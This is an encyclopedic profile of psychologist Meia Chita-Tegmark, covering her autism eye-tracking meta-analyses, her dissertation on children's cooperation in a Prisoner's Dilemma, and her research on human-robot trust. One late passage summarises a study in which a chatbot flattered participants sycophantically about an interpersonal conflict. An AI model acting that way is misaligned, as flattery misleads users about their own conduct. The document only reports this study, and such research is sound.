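# Meia Chita-Tegmark: from developmental psychology to co-founding the Future of Life Institute

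## Education, career and the eye-tracking studies of autism

Meia Chita-Tegmark is a psychologist whose research covers attention and language in autism, cooperation among children, and people's responses to robots. In 2014, while still a doctoral student, she co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

Chita-Tegmark earned a B.A. from Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca, Romania (2008), an M.Ed. from Harvard (2010) and a Ph.D. from Boston University (2018), according to her doctoral dissertation, *Social interactions and the prisoner's dilemma game* (Chita-Tegmark, 2018). Her earlier graduate research concerned autism spectrum disorder (ASD), a developmental condition marked by differences in social communication and by restricted or repetitive behaviour. *Eye-Tracking Measurements of Language Processing* (Chita-Tegmark,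 Nelson and Tager-Flusberg, 2014), presented at a conference in Atlanta, was an early report on infants at high risk of the condition. She then studied cooperation and aggression in children for her dissertation, advised by the psychologist Peter Blake. On her Boston University graduate-student page, *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, she wrote that "the role of social information in children's lives is the connecting thread."

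After her doctorate, she became a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Lab, according to *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, a short biography from WISE, an education initiative in Qatar. JoVE, a video journal of laboratory methods, lists her as one of six co-authors on a protocol for recording infants' EEG, the brain's electrical activity as measured by sensors on the scalp.

Her methods support different kinds of conclusions. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many earlier studies into one estimate, so its reliability depends partly on how well those studies measured their subjects. The computer game in her dissertation recorded what children did when they could cooperate with a partner or turn against them for points, which is real behaviour in an artificial setting. Alongside the game, she used written vignettes. In a vignette study, participants read or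 watch a short scenario and answer questions about it. Vignettes are inexpensive and let a researcher change one detail at a time, but they only record what people say they would think or do.

### Eye tracking and the 2015 language study

An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eyes and films them. The light leaves a small reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and the distance between that reflection and the pupil changes as the eye turns. The viewer first looks at a few known points on the screen so that the software can convert eye position into screen position. The software can then log the viewer's gaze many times a second.

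Chita-Tegmark used this equipment to study how toddlers understand words. About 13 to 20 per cent of children with an autistic older sibling develop ASD themselves, and those who don't develop it still tend to score lower on language tests. Such tests usually require a child to point at things or follow a stranger's instructions, which is much more demanding than looking at a picture, so a low score could reflect shyness or social difficulty rather than a small vocabulary.

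Chita-Tegmark, Arunachalam and colleagues (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Measurements of Language Processing*, tested 52 high-risk children who had not received an ASD diagnosis and 67 low-risk children, at 18, 24 or 36 months of age. Each child sat on a parent's lap, 60 centimetres from the tracker, and saw two photographs side by side. After three seconds a recorded voice told the child to look at one of them, which might show something familiar, such as a dog or a bottle, or less familiar, such as a weasel or a kiwi. The researchers analysed the children's gaze from 300 to 1,800 milliseconds after the noun began. They measured comprehension by the share of looking time spent on the correct picture, and processing speed by the delay before a child's gaze switched to it.

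At 36 months the high-risk children spent 63 per cent of that looking time on the right picture, against 74 per cent for the low-risk children. The two groups' speeds were about the same (476 and 496 milliseconds, a difference well within chance). Chita-Tegmark and colleagues concluded that slow processing was probably not what held back the high-risk children's vocabulary, and suggested that these children might make less use of social cues, such as another person's gaze, when learning words. The experiment did not measure social skill, so the suggestion about social cues is conjecture.

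The comparison at 36 months rests on only 38 children. Most children took part at a single age, so the data cannot show whether a gap developed in any one child. At 18 months both groups looked at the right picture barely more than half the time, which is close to chance, so the test could reveal little about any difference between them. *A Response to Blanc and Colleagues' Viewpoint on Gestalt Language Processing*, from December 2025, gives some support to the idea that processing itself is largely intact, though in a different population. It draws on eye-tracking studies of more than 300 autistic children, who on average followed speech word by word as they heard it.

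### From looking time to an effect size

Social attention is how much a person looks at people, faces and eyes rather than at other things in view. To measure it, researchers mark out parts of a picture or video, called areas of interest, and add up the time the person spends looking at each. In a typical study, *Visual Attention in Joint Attention Bids*, Ozdemir, Akin-Bulbul and Yildiz (2024) showed 112 toddlers, half of them with ASD, short videos of an actress at a table with toys on either side. She looked towards one toy, and in some videos also turned her head, pointed or said "Look!" The areas of interest included her face, her body, the target toy and the background. The toddlers with ASD spent less time looking at her face and the target toy than the other toddlers did.

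When Chita-Tegmark began pooling studies of this kind, the published findings conflicted. Guillon, Hadjikhani and colleagues (2014) concluded from a review, *Visual social attention in autism spectrum disorder*, that reduced attention to faces was not consistent across contexts. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of eye-tracking studies in children* (2014) also reported contradictory findings and pooled results from only 14 studies.

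Chita-Tegmark (2016), in *Social attention in ASD*, gathered 38 articles that had used eye tracking to compare people with ASD and typically developing people, meaning people without a developmental condition. A single study may report separate figures for eyes, mouths and bodies, and she merged these into one social area so that studies with different borders could sit on the same scale. The scale was the effect size *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation:

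$$d = \frac{M_{\text{typical}} - M_{\text{ASD}}}{s}$$

Here *M* is a group's average time looking at social things, and *s* is how far individuals typically fall from their group's average. Across the 38 articles, *d* averaged 0.55, with the ASD groups looking less.

She also checked whether eight features of the studies changed the result. Two were whether the groups were matched on verbal and on non-verbal intelligence, and a third was age. The other five described what was on the screen: whether it moved, whether it had sound, how closely it resembled everyday life, whether someone tried to catch the viewer's attention, and how much social content it had. Social content mattered most, and the gap was widest when the scene showed more than one person.

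If looking times in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with equal spread, an effect of 0.55 means that the average typically developing person looks at social things more than about 71 per cent of the ASD group do, and that the two curves overlap by about 78 per cent. If one person were picked at random from each group, the autistic person would look longer in roughly 35 pairs out of 100.

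This arithmetic also helps explain why the earlier studies disagreed. With 20 people in each group, a true difference of 0.55 would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten. Small studies of a real but moderate effect should therefore produce mixed results, so the null results did not refute it.

The same overlap rules out diagnosis from one such measurement. A rule that classed everyone below the midpoint between the two averages as autistic would correctly flag about 61 per cent of autistic people and wrongly flag about 39 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 children of whom 20 have ASD, it would flag 12 of the 20 and some 380 others, so only about 3 per cent of the flagged children would have the condition. A combination of many gaze measures might do better, and Frazier, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Gaze Differences to Social and Nonsocial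 Information*, thought it could become clinically useful.

### Where the missing attention goes

A single figure for social attention doesn't show what people with ASD look at instead. In her second meta-analysis, also from 2016, Chita-Tegmark used 68 articles to compute a separate average for each of six parts of the display.

| Part of the display | Effect size (*d*) | Group that looked longer |
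|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.33 | Typically developing |
| Mouth | 0.25 | Typically developing |
| Face | 0.40 | Typically developing |
| Body | 0.48 | ASD |
| Non-social elements | 0.34 | ASD |
| Whole screen | 0.53 | Typically developing |

If people with ASD look at the screen less overall, as the last row suggests, lack of interest in the task could explain some of the shortfall for faces. But a general loss of interest should lower looking time everywhere, and the ASD groups spent more time looking at bodies and objects. This suggests that they distributed their attention differently, probably in addition to being somewhat disengaged. The six averages do not all come from the same studies, so they cannot be added up to show how total looking time was divided.

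Chita-Tegmark (2016) reported in an erratum to the article that she had entered one 2008 study's standard errors as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so the mistake made the spread look too small and the effect too large. Correcting the values changed the averages slightly but not the conclusions.

### Later tests of the findings

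The overall gap has held up, though it may be smaller than 0.55. Hedger, Dubey and Chakrabarti (2020), in *Social orienting and social seeking behaviors in ASD*, pooled 96 articles with 5,195 participants and found a gap of 0.50. They included only experiments in which social and non-social things competed for attention, which excluded studies of a lone face on a blank background. They also checked for publication bias, the tendency of studies that find no effect to go unpublished. Their method estimated that 26 results were missing, and adding estimates for these lowered the average to 0.35. At that size, the two groups' distributions would overlap by about 86 per cent. Because the correction guesses at missing results from asymmetry in the published ones, 0.35 is a reason to suspect that 0.50 is too high, but not a reliable replacement for it.

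Frazier and colleagues analyzed 1,155 comparisons from 122 studies and found larger effects in studies with weaker design or reporting. The main effects were still medium-sized in the most rigorous studies.

Chita-Tegmark's result about scenes with several people has held up best, and later work refined it. Frazier and colleagues found their largest differences for eyes (0.47) and whole faces (0.50) when the material showed people interacting. Hedger and colleagues distinguished interaction from mere presence. They found an effect of 0.76 when people on the screen interacted with one another, 0.45 when there was no interaction, and 0.29 when someone on the screen addressed the viewer. Interaction was the only study feature they examined that still predicted the size of the effect after they controlled for the others. The number of people in a scene was probably a rough proxy for interaction,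 which requires at least two people.

Her averages look least secure for the mouth. A 2021 synthesis of 75 articles, covering 4,209 people, confirmed that autistic people spent less time looking at the eyes at every age, but found no reliable overall difference for the mouth. Results for the mouth varied with age and between Western and Eastern samples. Riddiford, Enticott and colleagues came to a similar view in *Gaze and social functioning associations in autism spectrum disorder*, which reviewed 95 studies comparing autistic people's gaze with their social abilities or symptom severity. More looking at faces and eyes tended to go with better social functioning. Looking at the mouth had no such consistent association, and some people may do it to follow speech.

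Even the robust findings depend on what viewers are doing. Most experiments let people look freely. *Social Attention Deficits in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* compared 23 autistic and 23 typically developing children and adolescents. The typically developing group looked at faces sooner and for longer, but the autistic group resembled them when the task was to tell a story from a picture book. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed inability to attend to faces. It suggests that the pooled averages describe how people look when they haven't been given a reason to look at faces.

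The samples behind these averages are also narrow. In the studies that Hedger and colleagues pooled, males outnumbered females by about six to one, and most eye-tracking research on autism comes from Western countries. For *Eye tracking demonstrates the influence of autistic traits on social attention*, Nair, Hedger and colleagues (2025) gave one of the standard tasks to 121 young adults from the general population in Kerala, India, showing them pairs of pictures, one with people and one without. Participants strongly preferred the pictures of people, and the preference vanished when the researchers scrambled the images, so colour and contrast alone cannot explain it. Those who reported more autistic traits looked at the people less, while traits of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder made no detectable difference. The link with autistic traits was modest. Of those traits, difficulty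 with social interaction had the strongest correlation with looking time, at −0.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between participants.

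## The doctoral experiment on cooperation and aggression in children

Chita-Tegmark published her 2016 meta-analyses as a doctoral student, but separately from her doctorate. Her dissertation under Peter Blake is about the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of several rounds in which each player gains by defecting in a single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. She wanted to know whether children treat the game as a real social encounter, and whether aggressive children play it differently.

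Psychologists distinguish two forms of aggression in children. Reactive aggression is an impulsive, angry response to a real or imagined threat. Proactive aggression is a calculated attempt to gain something, for example through intimidation. Many children who show one form also show the other, so the two are hard to separate. Researchers have mostly measured them by asking parents or teachers how often a child does things like hitting back when teased.

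Researchers have also used vignettes, usually with the Social Information Processing model of the psychologists Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge. In this model, a child in a social situation takes in the cues, judges what the other person intended, chooses a goal, thinks of possible responses, and evaluates them before acting. A vignette can show that a child sees malice in an accident. But it stops at the child's first reaction, so it can't show what the child would do if the other person then tried to make peace.

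Game theorists, by contrast, recorded real choices for real rewards but seldom asked players about their reasons, and Chita-Tegmark knew of no study that had asked children about theirs in this game. Some psychologists had built computer games to provoke aggression, but in those games a child could not cooperate with the opponent and lost nothing directly by being hostile.

### The game and its programmed partners

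The design grew out of an earlier experiment. Blake, Rand and colleagues (2015), in *The shadow of the future promotes cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had 64 children with an average age of 11.6 play one another anonymously on laptops. Some met a new partner every round, while others kept the same partner for six rounds and cooperated more. After defecting against a partner who had cooperated, children with serious conduct problems returned to cooperation 15 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the other children. However, the conduct-problem group had only three children, and because the opponents were other children, each child faced a different history of cooperation and defection.

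Chita-Tegmark kept the buttons and payoffs but replaced the live opponents with computer programs, so she could compare how different children responded to the same treatment. Her 167 participants were 9 to 11 years old. Pressing "Push" sent three coins to the partner, and pressing "Pull" brought one coin to the child. If both pushed, each got 3 points, and if both pulled, each got 1. A child who pulled while the partner pushed got 4 and left the partner with nothing. Pushing therefore counted as cooperation and pulling as defection, though the instructions never used those words. The children had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before starting, and later exchanged their points for prizes.

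Each child played ten rounds against each of three partners. The first partner always used Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the opening round and then copying the child's previous move. Another cooperated in every round except 3 and 7, and the remaining one cooperated only in those two rounds. About half the children played the cooperative partner before the uncooperative one, and the rest played them in the opposite order.

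The researchers told the children that the partners were other children on the internet. Afterwards they sent parents a form explaining the deception, and at the two participating schools an experimenter discussed it with the class.

### What forgiveness costs

Chita-Tegmark compared the children's moves with Tit-for-Tat and two other standard strategies. A Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player repeats a move that has just earned 3 or 4 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. A Grim player cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

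Against the mostly cooperative partner, a Tit-for-Tat player and a Grim player both earn 3, 3 and 0 points in the first three rounds, and both retaliate in round 4 for 4 points. The Tit-for-Tat player then goes back to cooperating, loses out again in round 7, retaliates in round 8, and finishes with 26 points. The Grim player keeps defecting, collects 4 points in every remaining round except the seventh, and finishes with 31. A child who defects from the start does better still, with 34. The payoffs give these totals for all three partners:

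| Child's strategy | Tit-for-Tat partner | 80% cooperating partner | 80% defecting partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 24 | 6 | 60 |
| Always defect | 13 | 34 | 16 | 63 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 30 | 26 | 13 | 69 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 30 | 28 | 11 | 69 |
| Grim | 30 | 31 | 15 | 76 |

Persistent defection lowered a child's score only against the Tit-for-Tat partner. The other two partners followed a script whatever the child did, so a child lost nothing by continuing to defect after a betrayal and gave up a point each time they returned to cooperation. Unforgiving play against these two partners shows that a child declined to make that small sacrifice, but not whether the child was angry, expected another betrayal, or had simply noticed that defecting went unpunished.

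Chita-Tegmark recognised this ambiguity and proposed asking children before each round what they expected their partner to do. Defecting would suggest mistrust if the child expected the partner to defect, and exploitation if the child expected cooperation. The economist Johannes Hörner had made a similar point about the 2015 experiment, telling the Yale Daily News that much depends on the children's motives, which researchers cannot observe.

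### What the children did and how they explained it

The children cooperated in 35.7 per cent of rounds. They were much more likely to cooperate just after their partner had, so they were not pressing buttons at random. About one in ten always defected. Older children cooperated more and played more like Tit-for-Tat.

The children's moves matched Grim in 69 per cent of rounds, Tit-for-Tat in 62 per cent and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift in 54 per cent. Chita-Tegmark noted that Grim fitted better than constant defection, which matched 64.3 per cent of moves, and took this as a sign that children respond to a partner's defection. But the margin is small, and the two strategies are hard to tell apart. A Grim player always defects after a partner's first defection, so it makes the same moves as a constant defector in 16 of the 20 rounds against the scripted partners. The 64.3 per cent is the children's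 overall defection rate, so most of the match with Grim reflects how often they defected. The rise in cooperation after a partner cooperated is better evidence that the children were responding to their partners.

After the last game, the children explained in their own words why they and their partners had pushed or pulled. About 46 per cent gave self-interested reasons for their own play, such as winning points or tricking the partner. About 35 per cent gave what Chita-Tegmark called interpersonal reasons, meaning trust, reciprocity, fairness or joint gain. The children also attributed motives to the programs. Half thought a partner had cooperated out of kindness, and one child wrote of a partner's defections that "they were trying to be selfish (but I'm not being accusatory)". These answers are good evidence that many children felt they were playing with someone.

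The children's explanations were also associated with their behaviour. Children who gave interpersonal reasons had 2.59 times the odds of cooperating in a given round, and those who gave self-interested reasons had 0.57 times the odds. If a child would otherwise cooperate 30 per cent of the time, that would correspond to about 53 per cent for a child who gave interpersonal reasons and about 20 per cent for one who gave self-interested reasons.

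It is less clear that the motives caused the choices. The children gave their reasons only once, after thirty rounds with three very different partners, so they may have been making sense of what they had already done. The link is also partly true by definition, because a child who wrote that they copied the partner's last move was describing a pattern of play as much as a motive.

Chita-Tegmark was struck that few children saw cooperation as a way to earn more. Only 3.6 per cent mentioned joint gain as a reason for their own choices, whereas adults in an earlier study mostly cooperated to earn more in the long run. She suggested that the buttons may have contributed, since pushing coins towards someone looks like giving and pulling them looks like taking. The payoffs are another possible explanation, because defecting was the most profitable choice in every round against two of the three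 partners. A child who wanted points and avoided cooperation had therefore not necessarily misunderstood the game.

### Reactive aggression and the failure to forgive

The parents rated their children on eleven items, six about reactive and five about proactive aggression. Chita-Tegmark split the children at the median of each scale. A score of 4 or more out of 12 counted as high reactive aggression, which put 58 children in the high group and 95 in the low group. She predicted that the high group would react more strongly when a partner defected and would take longer to forgive.

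The high group did cooperate less overall, with odds about a third lower. The gap depended on what had happened in the previous round:

| Previous round | Low reactive aggression: cooperated next | High reactive aggression: cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 58% | 58% |
| Child cooperated, partner defected | 20% | 15% |
| Child defected, partner cooperated | 43% | 27% |
| Both defected | 29% | 21% |

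Both groups kept up mutual cooperation equally well, and nearly everyone retaliated after a betrayal. The groups differed reliably only after the child's own defection, when the low group was more willing to return to cooperation. There were signs of this pattern in the three children in the 2015 experiment, and here it appeared in a much larger group. Girls had cooperated far more than boys in 2015, but gender made no overall difference in the dissertation.

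Chita-Tegmark's main evidence for a Grim-like grudge comes from the game against the mostly cooperative partner. Among low-reactive children, cooperation fell from 54 per cent in round 3 to 26 per cent in round 4, after the partner's first defection, and recovered to 44 per cent in round 5. Among high-reactive children, it fell from 38 to 22 per cent and then rose to 31 per cent, but this rise was not statistically significant. Across all the rounds she classed as recovery, the high-reactive group's odds of cooperating were about half those of the low-reactive group. She also found that children whose play matched Grim more closely were more likely to be in the high-reactive group, and concluded that highly reactive children never recovered from the partner's first defection.

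That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the figures. Players moved simultaneously, so when the children chose in round 3, they did not know the partner would defect. The groups were already 16 percentage points apart in that round, and they were 13 points apart in round 5. The early gap was not statistically significant when she tested rounds 2 and 3 together, and it may be partly noise. Still, the results could be explained about as well by one group being somewhat less cooperative throughout as by its being slower to forgive. The match with Grim doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a child who defects more will also match Grim more closely.

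Only the Tit-for-Tat partner responded to the child's moves. Against it, the two groups did not differ in how much they cooperated, although play that more closely matched the Grim strategy was still associated with high reactive aggression. So the evidence that reactively aggressive children cooperate less is strongest for the games in which defecting carried no penalty.

The children also showed no sign of carrying a grudge over to other people. Both groups started at similar levels with each new partner, and it made no difference whether they had just played the cooperative or the uncooperative program. Chita-Tegmark found this hopeful and somewhat surprising, because one might expect an easily provoked child to distrust everyone after a bad experience.

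The labels "high" and "low" need some caution. A median split puts a child who scored 3 in a different group from one who scored 4, but in the same group as one who scored 0. Few of the children were very aggressive. Their average on the reactive scale was a quarter of the maximum, compared with about two-thirds among children with disruptive behaviour disorders in an earlier study. The ratings came only from parents, who often disagree with teachers about the same child. Most of the children were well-off. Of the 167, 109 took part from home and generally came from upper-middle-class, highly educated families, and 36 attended a private school for gifted children. The other 22 came from a charter school in a poorer community.

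### Proactive aggression

Chita-Tegmark expected proactively aggressive children to exploit cooperative partners and to defect in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. They did neither. The children as a whole did not defect more in the last round than in the one before, even though the screen showed that it was the last.

The high-proactive group returned to cooperation more often after both players had defected, in 30 per cent of cases against 25 per cent. After she controlled for reactive aggression, their odds of doing so were about twice as high. She interpreted this as an attempt to escape a low-paying deadlock, which would fit children motivated by gain. Her interpretation is plausible, but the result is tentative because nearly half the children scored zero for proactive aggression, and the high group was 33 children who scored at least 2 out of 10.

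### Stories compared with play

Before the game, the children read six short stories designed to test the Social Information Processing model. Three ended badly. In one of these, another child steps on the reader's homework and leaves a muddy footprint. The other three, which were new, ended well. In one, a child puts down a jar of blue paint just when the reader needs it. The other child's intention was always unclear. The children judged whether the act was deliberate, said how they would respond, and evaluated that response.

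Researchers had mostly applied the model to hostile encounters, but the results from the new stories suggested that part of it also applies to friendly ones. Children who thought the other child meant harm were more likely to say they would be mean in return, and those who saw a kind intention were more likely to say they would be nice. In both kinds of story, children were also more likely to say they would respond in a given way if they found it easy to do so.

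But children's answers to the stories, whether hostile or friendly, did not predict how much they cooperated in the game. Chita-Tegmark also did not find the link that some earlier studies had reported between seeing hostile intentions and reactive aggression. Children who chose meaner responses in the stories did tend to get higher overall aggression ratings from their parents, so the stories had some value as a measure.

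Chita-Tegmark pointed out that the tasks differ in important ways. A story describes one act by one person, while the game is a series of joint decisions in which even a selfish player may have reason to cooperate. The result is a good reason not to treat a child's answers to vignettes as a substitute for observing behaviour, but because the tasks differ, it doesn't show that vignettes are useless.

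### Publication and follow-up

The experiment seems never to have become a journal article. Blake (2019) listed three conference presentations of it in a curriculum vitae, in Budapest and Philadelphia in 2018 and in Baltimore in 2019, but no paper published or under review. *Publications*, Boston University's list of articles from Blake's laboratory through 2025, does not include one either.

Blake sought funding to extend the method. The US National Institute of Mental Health did not fund a proposal for almost $2 million to use the game as a real-time measure of children's aggression, but the John Templeton Foundation gave $233,917 for a smaller project on forgiveness. According to the foundation, the project would again use programmed partners who betray the child, this time with children aged 6 to 11, to test whether reactive aggression makes forgiveness less likely. It would also examine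 empathy, self-control and the motives behind forgiveness, which the dissertation had left open. The project was meant to produce at least two empirical papers, but the laboratory lists none on the subject.

Other researchers have continued to study cooperation in children but have asked different questions. Bašić, Bindra and colleagues (2024), in *The roots of cooperation*, used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 929 children aged 3 to 6 to compare reciprocity with punishment by a third party. A project described in Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation* tested more than 400 children in five societies and found that both children and adults tended to favour forgiveness over punishment.

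## Research at Tufts on how people judge and trust robots

In her dissertation experiment, Chita-Tegmark led children to believe that computer programs were other children. At Tufts University, she studied how far people judge a machine as they would judge a person when they know it is a machine. This work is part of human-robot interaction, the study of how people perceive, trust and behave towards robots.

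Matthias Scheutz, a professor of computer and cognitive science, directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts. According to the laboratory's *Our Team* page, he works on robots that can converse in ordinary language, learn from instructions and deal with ethical questions. Chita-Tegmark was there by 2019, when her first papers with Scheutz appeared, and the University of Colorado introduced her as a Tufts postdoctoral scholar when she spoke there in 2021. Her current status is unclear. In August 2026 her Future of Life Institute profile still listed the laboratory as the place where she conducts research, but the laboratory's page did not list her in early December. The profile gives her interests as artificial social agents in healthcare and the effects of new technology on social life and emotional well-being.

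### Robots between people

A socially assistive robot helps people through conversation, encouragement or other social behaviour rather than physical work. It might remind a patient to take a pill or coach them through an exercise. Most clinical studies of such robots had examined whether patients got healthier or accepted the robot. Chita-Tegmark was more interested in how a robot affects a patient's relationships with other people.

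In *Assistive Robots for the Social Management of Health* (2020), Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz argued that illness can make it harder to deal with other people, and that isolation then makes the illness worse. They suggested that a robot might help break this cycle by supporting the patient's contact with others. They listed five ways it could do this: changing how others see the patient, improving the patient's own social behaviour, changing the behaviour of others, giving an encounter some structure, or changing how the patient feels.

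They already had some evidence for the first of these. In *Effects of Assistive Robot Behavior on Impressions of Patient Psychological Attributes*, Chita-Tegmark, Ackerman and Scheutz (2019) pointed out that the impression a patient makes can affect their care. In one earlier experiment, doctors were almost three times as likely to recommend intensive care for a hypothetical patient who sounded upbeat and courageous as for one who sounded sad and discouraged.

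In their own vignette study, American adults recruited online watched a dialogue appear as text at about the speed of speech. In the dialogue, a health care provider notices that a patient has a robot to monitor treatment and, with the patient's permission, asks the robot for a report. About half the participants read a task-centred report, on how faithfully the patient had followed the plan, and the others read a patient-centred report, on the patient's needs and choices. In both versions, the patient had failed to keep to the medication and exercise schedules the same number of times.

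The 188 people who passed an attention check then rated the robot and the patient from 0 to 4. One set of questions was about the robot's emotional intelligence, its ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. The effect sizes below are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Rating | Task-centred report | Patient-centred report | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's emotional intelligence | 1.17 | 1.53 | 0.45 |
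| Trust in the robot | 1.80 | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| Willingness to use such a robot | 2.15 | 2.33 | 0.15 |
| Impression of the patient | 1.53 | 1.93 | 0.69 |

Only the first and last differences were statistically significant. The effect on the patient's image was fairly large, bigger than the gap in social attention that Chita-Tegmark had found between autistic and typically developing people. But 2 is the middle of the scale, so the more respectful report raised the patient's rating only from mildly unfavourable to about neutral.

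A second round, with 254 usable participants, replaced the patient with a weight-loss client, a dance student or a volunteer firefighter. The person-centred report again improved the person's image, and this time it also raised trust in the robot. The trust results from the two rounds are largely consistent, since the effect was about 0.26, close to the earlier 0.20, and the second round had more people. The effect on trust was no longer quite statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age and gender.

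The weight-loss client's score rose least, from 1.76 to 1.87, while the dance student's rose from 1.54 to 2.04. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues suggested that people know how hard dieting is and sympathise whatever the robot reports. However, the variation between the three settings was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

They concluded that robots could improve relationships in healthcare and elsewhere, and that designers should watch for the opposite effect. They found it remarkable that a scripted machine, with no beliefs or attitudes of its own, could sway people's opinion of someone else. But the experiment can't show that the robot mattered much, because no group read the same words from a human assistant or a printed chart. The wording alone might account for the whole effect. The participants also knew nothing else about the patient, whereas a nurse who has met the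 patient will already have an impression and may pay less attention to the robot's phrasing.

### Gender and apparent empathy

In *Gender effects in perceptions of robots and humans with varying emotional intelligence*, Chita-Tegmark, Lohani and Scheutz (2019) examined whether people apply gender stereotypes to robots. In the first of three experiments, 197 people each watched one of eight versions of an office scene. A supervisor reprimands an employee for submitting the wrong coordinates and leaves the room. A colleague then either reassures the employee and offers help, or complains of having no time to "pick up your slack". The colleague was a person in half the versions and a robot in the rest. The robot was always the same PR2, an angular research machine with a head, torso and arms, but it was named either Peter or Katie and had a matching synthetic voice.

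Viewers recognised the difference between the kind and the cold colleague as readily in robots as in humans. They also rated male colleagues as more emotionally intelligent than female ones, whether human or robot. Behaviour accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain, and gender for only 4 per cent.

To check whether the male voice had simply sounded warmer, the researchers showed another 197 people the dialogue as text without audio, and the male names still scored higher. In the third experiment, 100 people read a version without names and ranked six names by how likely the colleague was to have them. They ranked male names as more likely for the cold colleague and female names as more likely for the kind one. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues concluded that people expect more empathy from women, and so penalise a female robot for coldness and give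 a male one extra credit for kindness.

That explanation fits the results, but the researchers measured expectations and ratings in different people, so they could not check whether those with the strongest expectations gave the most biased ratings. Each video also had an all-male or all-female cast, so when the robot was Katie, the supervisor and the employee were women too. Viewers may have been reacting partly to a cold reply addressed to a woman rather than to the robot's gender. The results are therefore weak support for the paper's design advice, including its suggestion that a male voice might be safer for a robot likely to make social blunders.

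The third experiment shows an advantage of vignettes, which can leave out a robot's appearance and voice. A physical robot always has some appearance and usually a voice. Researchers can also assign people to versions at random and attribute any difference in first impressions to the wording. But the participants only read one short scene and did not take part in it. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues noted that people think differently when they take part in an interaction, and called for live studies. Her dissertation was another reason for caution, because children's answers to stories had not predicted how they played with a partner. Their next paper, *The Interplay between Emotional Intelligence, Trust, and Gender in human-robot interaction* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020), still used vignettes, and varied the robot's trustworthiness as well as its gender and emotional intelligence.

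### What a trust questionnaire assumes

Researchers measure trust in robots by behaviour, such as whether a person follows the robot's directions, or by questionnaire. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed one such questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, and cut it from 62 items to 32 and then to 16, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). Eight of the 16 items concern performance, with words such as "reliable" and "capable", and the rest concern moral trust, meaning whether the robot is ethical and sincere.

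A researcher who averages such ratings assumes that every word means something when applied to the robot, and that a low number expresses a lack of trust. Both assumptions fail for a person who thinks a machine can be neither sincere nor insincere. The same opinion of the robot could give this person different average scores, depending on how they handle the moral items. Suppose they give the robot 6 out of 7 on all eight performance items. If the form requires an answer to every item, they might put 0 for the eight moral items, for an average of 3, or choose the midpoint, for an average of 4.75. If they could skip those items, their average would be 6.

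In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark, Law, Rabb and Scheutz tested how often people find questions that measure trust inapplicable to robots. Participants could answer that an item did not apply to the robot in the study, or to robots in general. In the first study, 78 people considered a non-humanoid robot in a fire evacuation and marked several items as inapplicable, including "This robot is principled". The second study, with 126 people, used a humanoid robot that played a game, and participants marked items as inapplicable at different rates than in the first.

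The rates changed even for the answer about robots in general, even though a belief that no robot can be principled shouldn't depend on which robot is on the screen. People apparently don't have a settled view of what robots can be, and form one partly from the robot they are shown.

Overall trust scores stayed much the same despite the "not applicable" answers, so the published averages are probably not far off. Interpreting them is harder, because a low score for sincerity might mean either that people thought the robot was deceptive or that they thought the word made no sense for a robot. A humanoid might outscore an evacuation robot on moral trust only because more people found the questions meaningful. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by offering a "not applicable" answer and reporting how often people choose it.

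Consistent answers do not solve this problem. According to the HRI Scale Database, the questionnaire's developers reported its reliability (how well the items agree with one another) but no test of its validity (whether they measure trust). Very high agreement can even be a bad sign. In the gender experiments, the 24 items on emotional intelligence agreed almost perfectly (0.99 out of a maximum of 1), and Chita-Tegmark and colleagues suspected that a single scene had given viewers only a crude overall impression.

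Some researchers respond by designing separate trust measures for robots. In *Old Wine in New Bottles*, Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert saw no compelling reason to prefer these to measures designed for people until there is evidence that the robot measures work better. The 2021 results suggest that a robot-specific measure wouldn't be enough, since the same item can seem applicable to one robot but not another.

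### Chatbots and live collaboration

Moral words may seem less strange when applied to a chatbot, which can flatter its users or tell them something false. In *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025), researchers treated honesty and benevolence as parts of trust, along with competence, reliability and two other qualities. People who didn't intend to use such chatbots trusted them least, as one would expect if the measure worked. But this result doesn't show what respondents meant by a benevolent chatbot.

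*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) uses a later version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. The researchers had a chatbot respond sycophantically to participants in a conversation about an interpersonal conflict. They measured trust and other perceptions of the chatbot, and asked participants whether they had been in the right and whether they ought to apologise. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not its influence on them. People's opinion of a system, which is all a trust questionnaire measures, is therefore a poor guide to its influence on them. The researchers also relied on self-reports to measure influence, so the study does not show whether anyone apologised.

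*Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) studied trust during live work with a robot. Participants filled in items from two trust scales, one of which Chita-Tegmark and her colleagues had examined in 2021. The researchers warned that such scales may miss changes in trust from moment to moment, and interpreted the answers alongside records of what participants did.

### Attachment to robots

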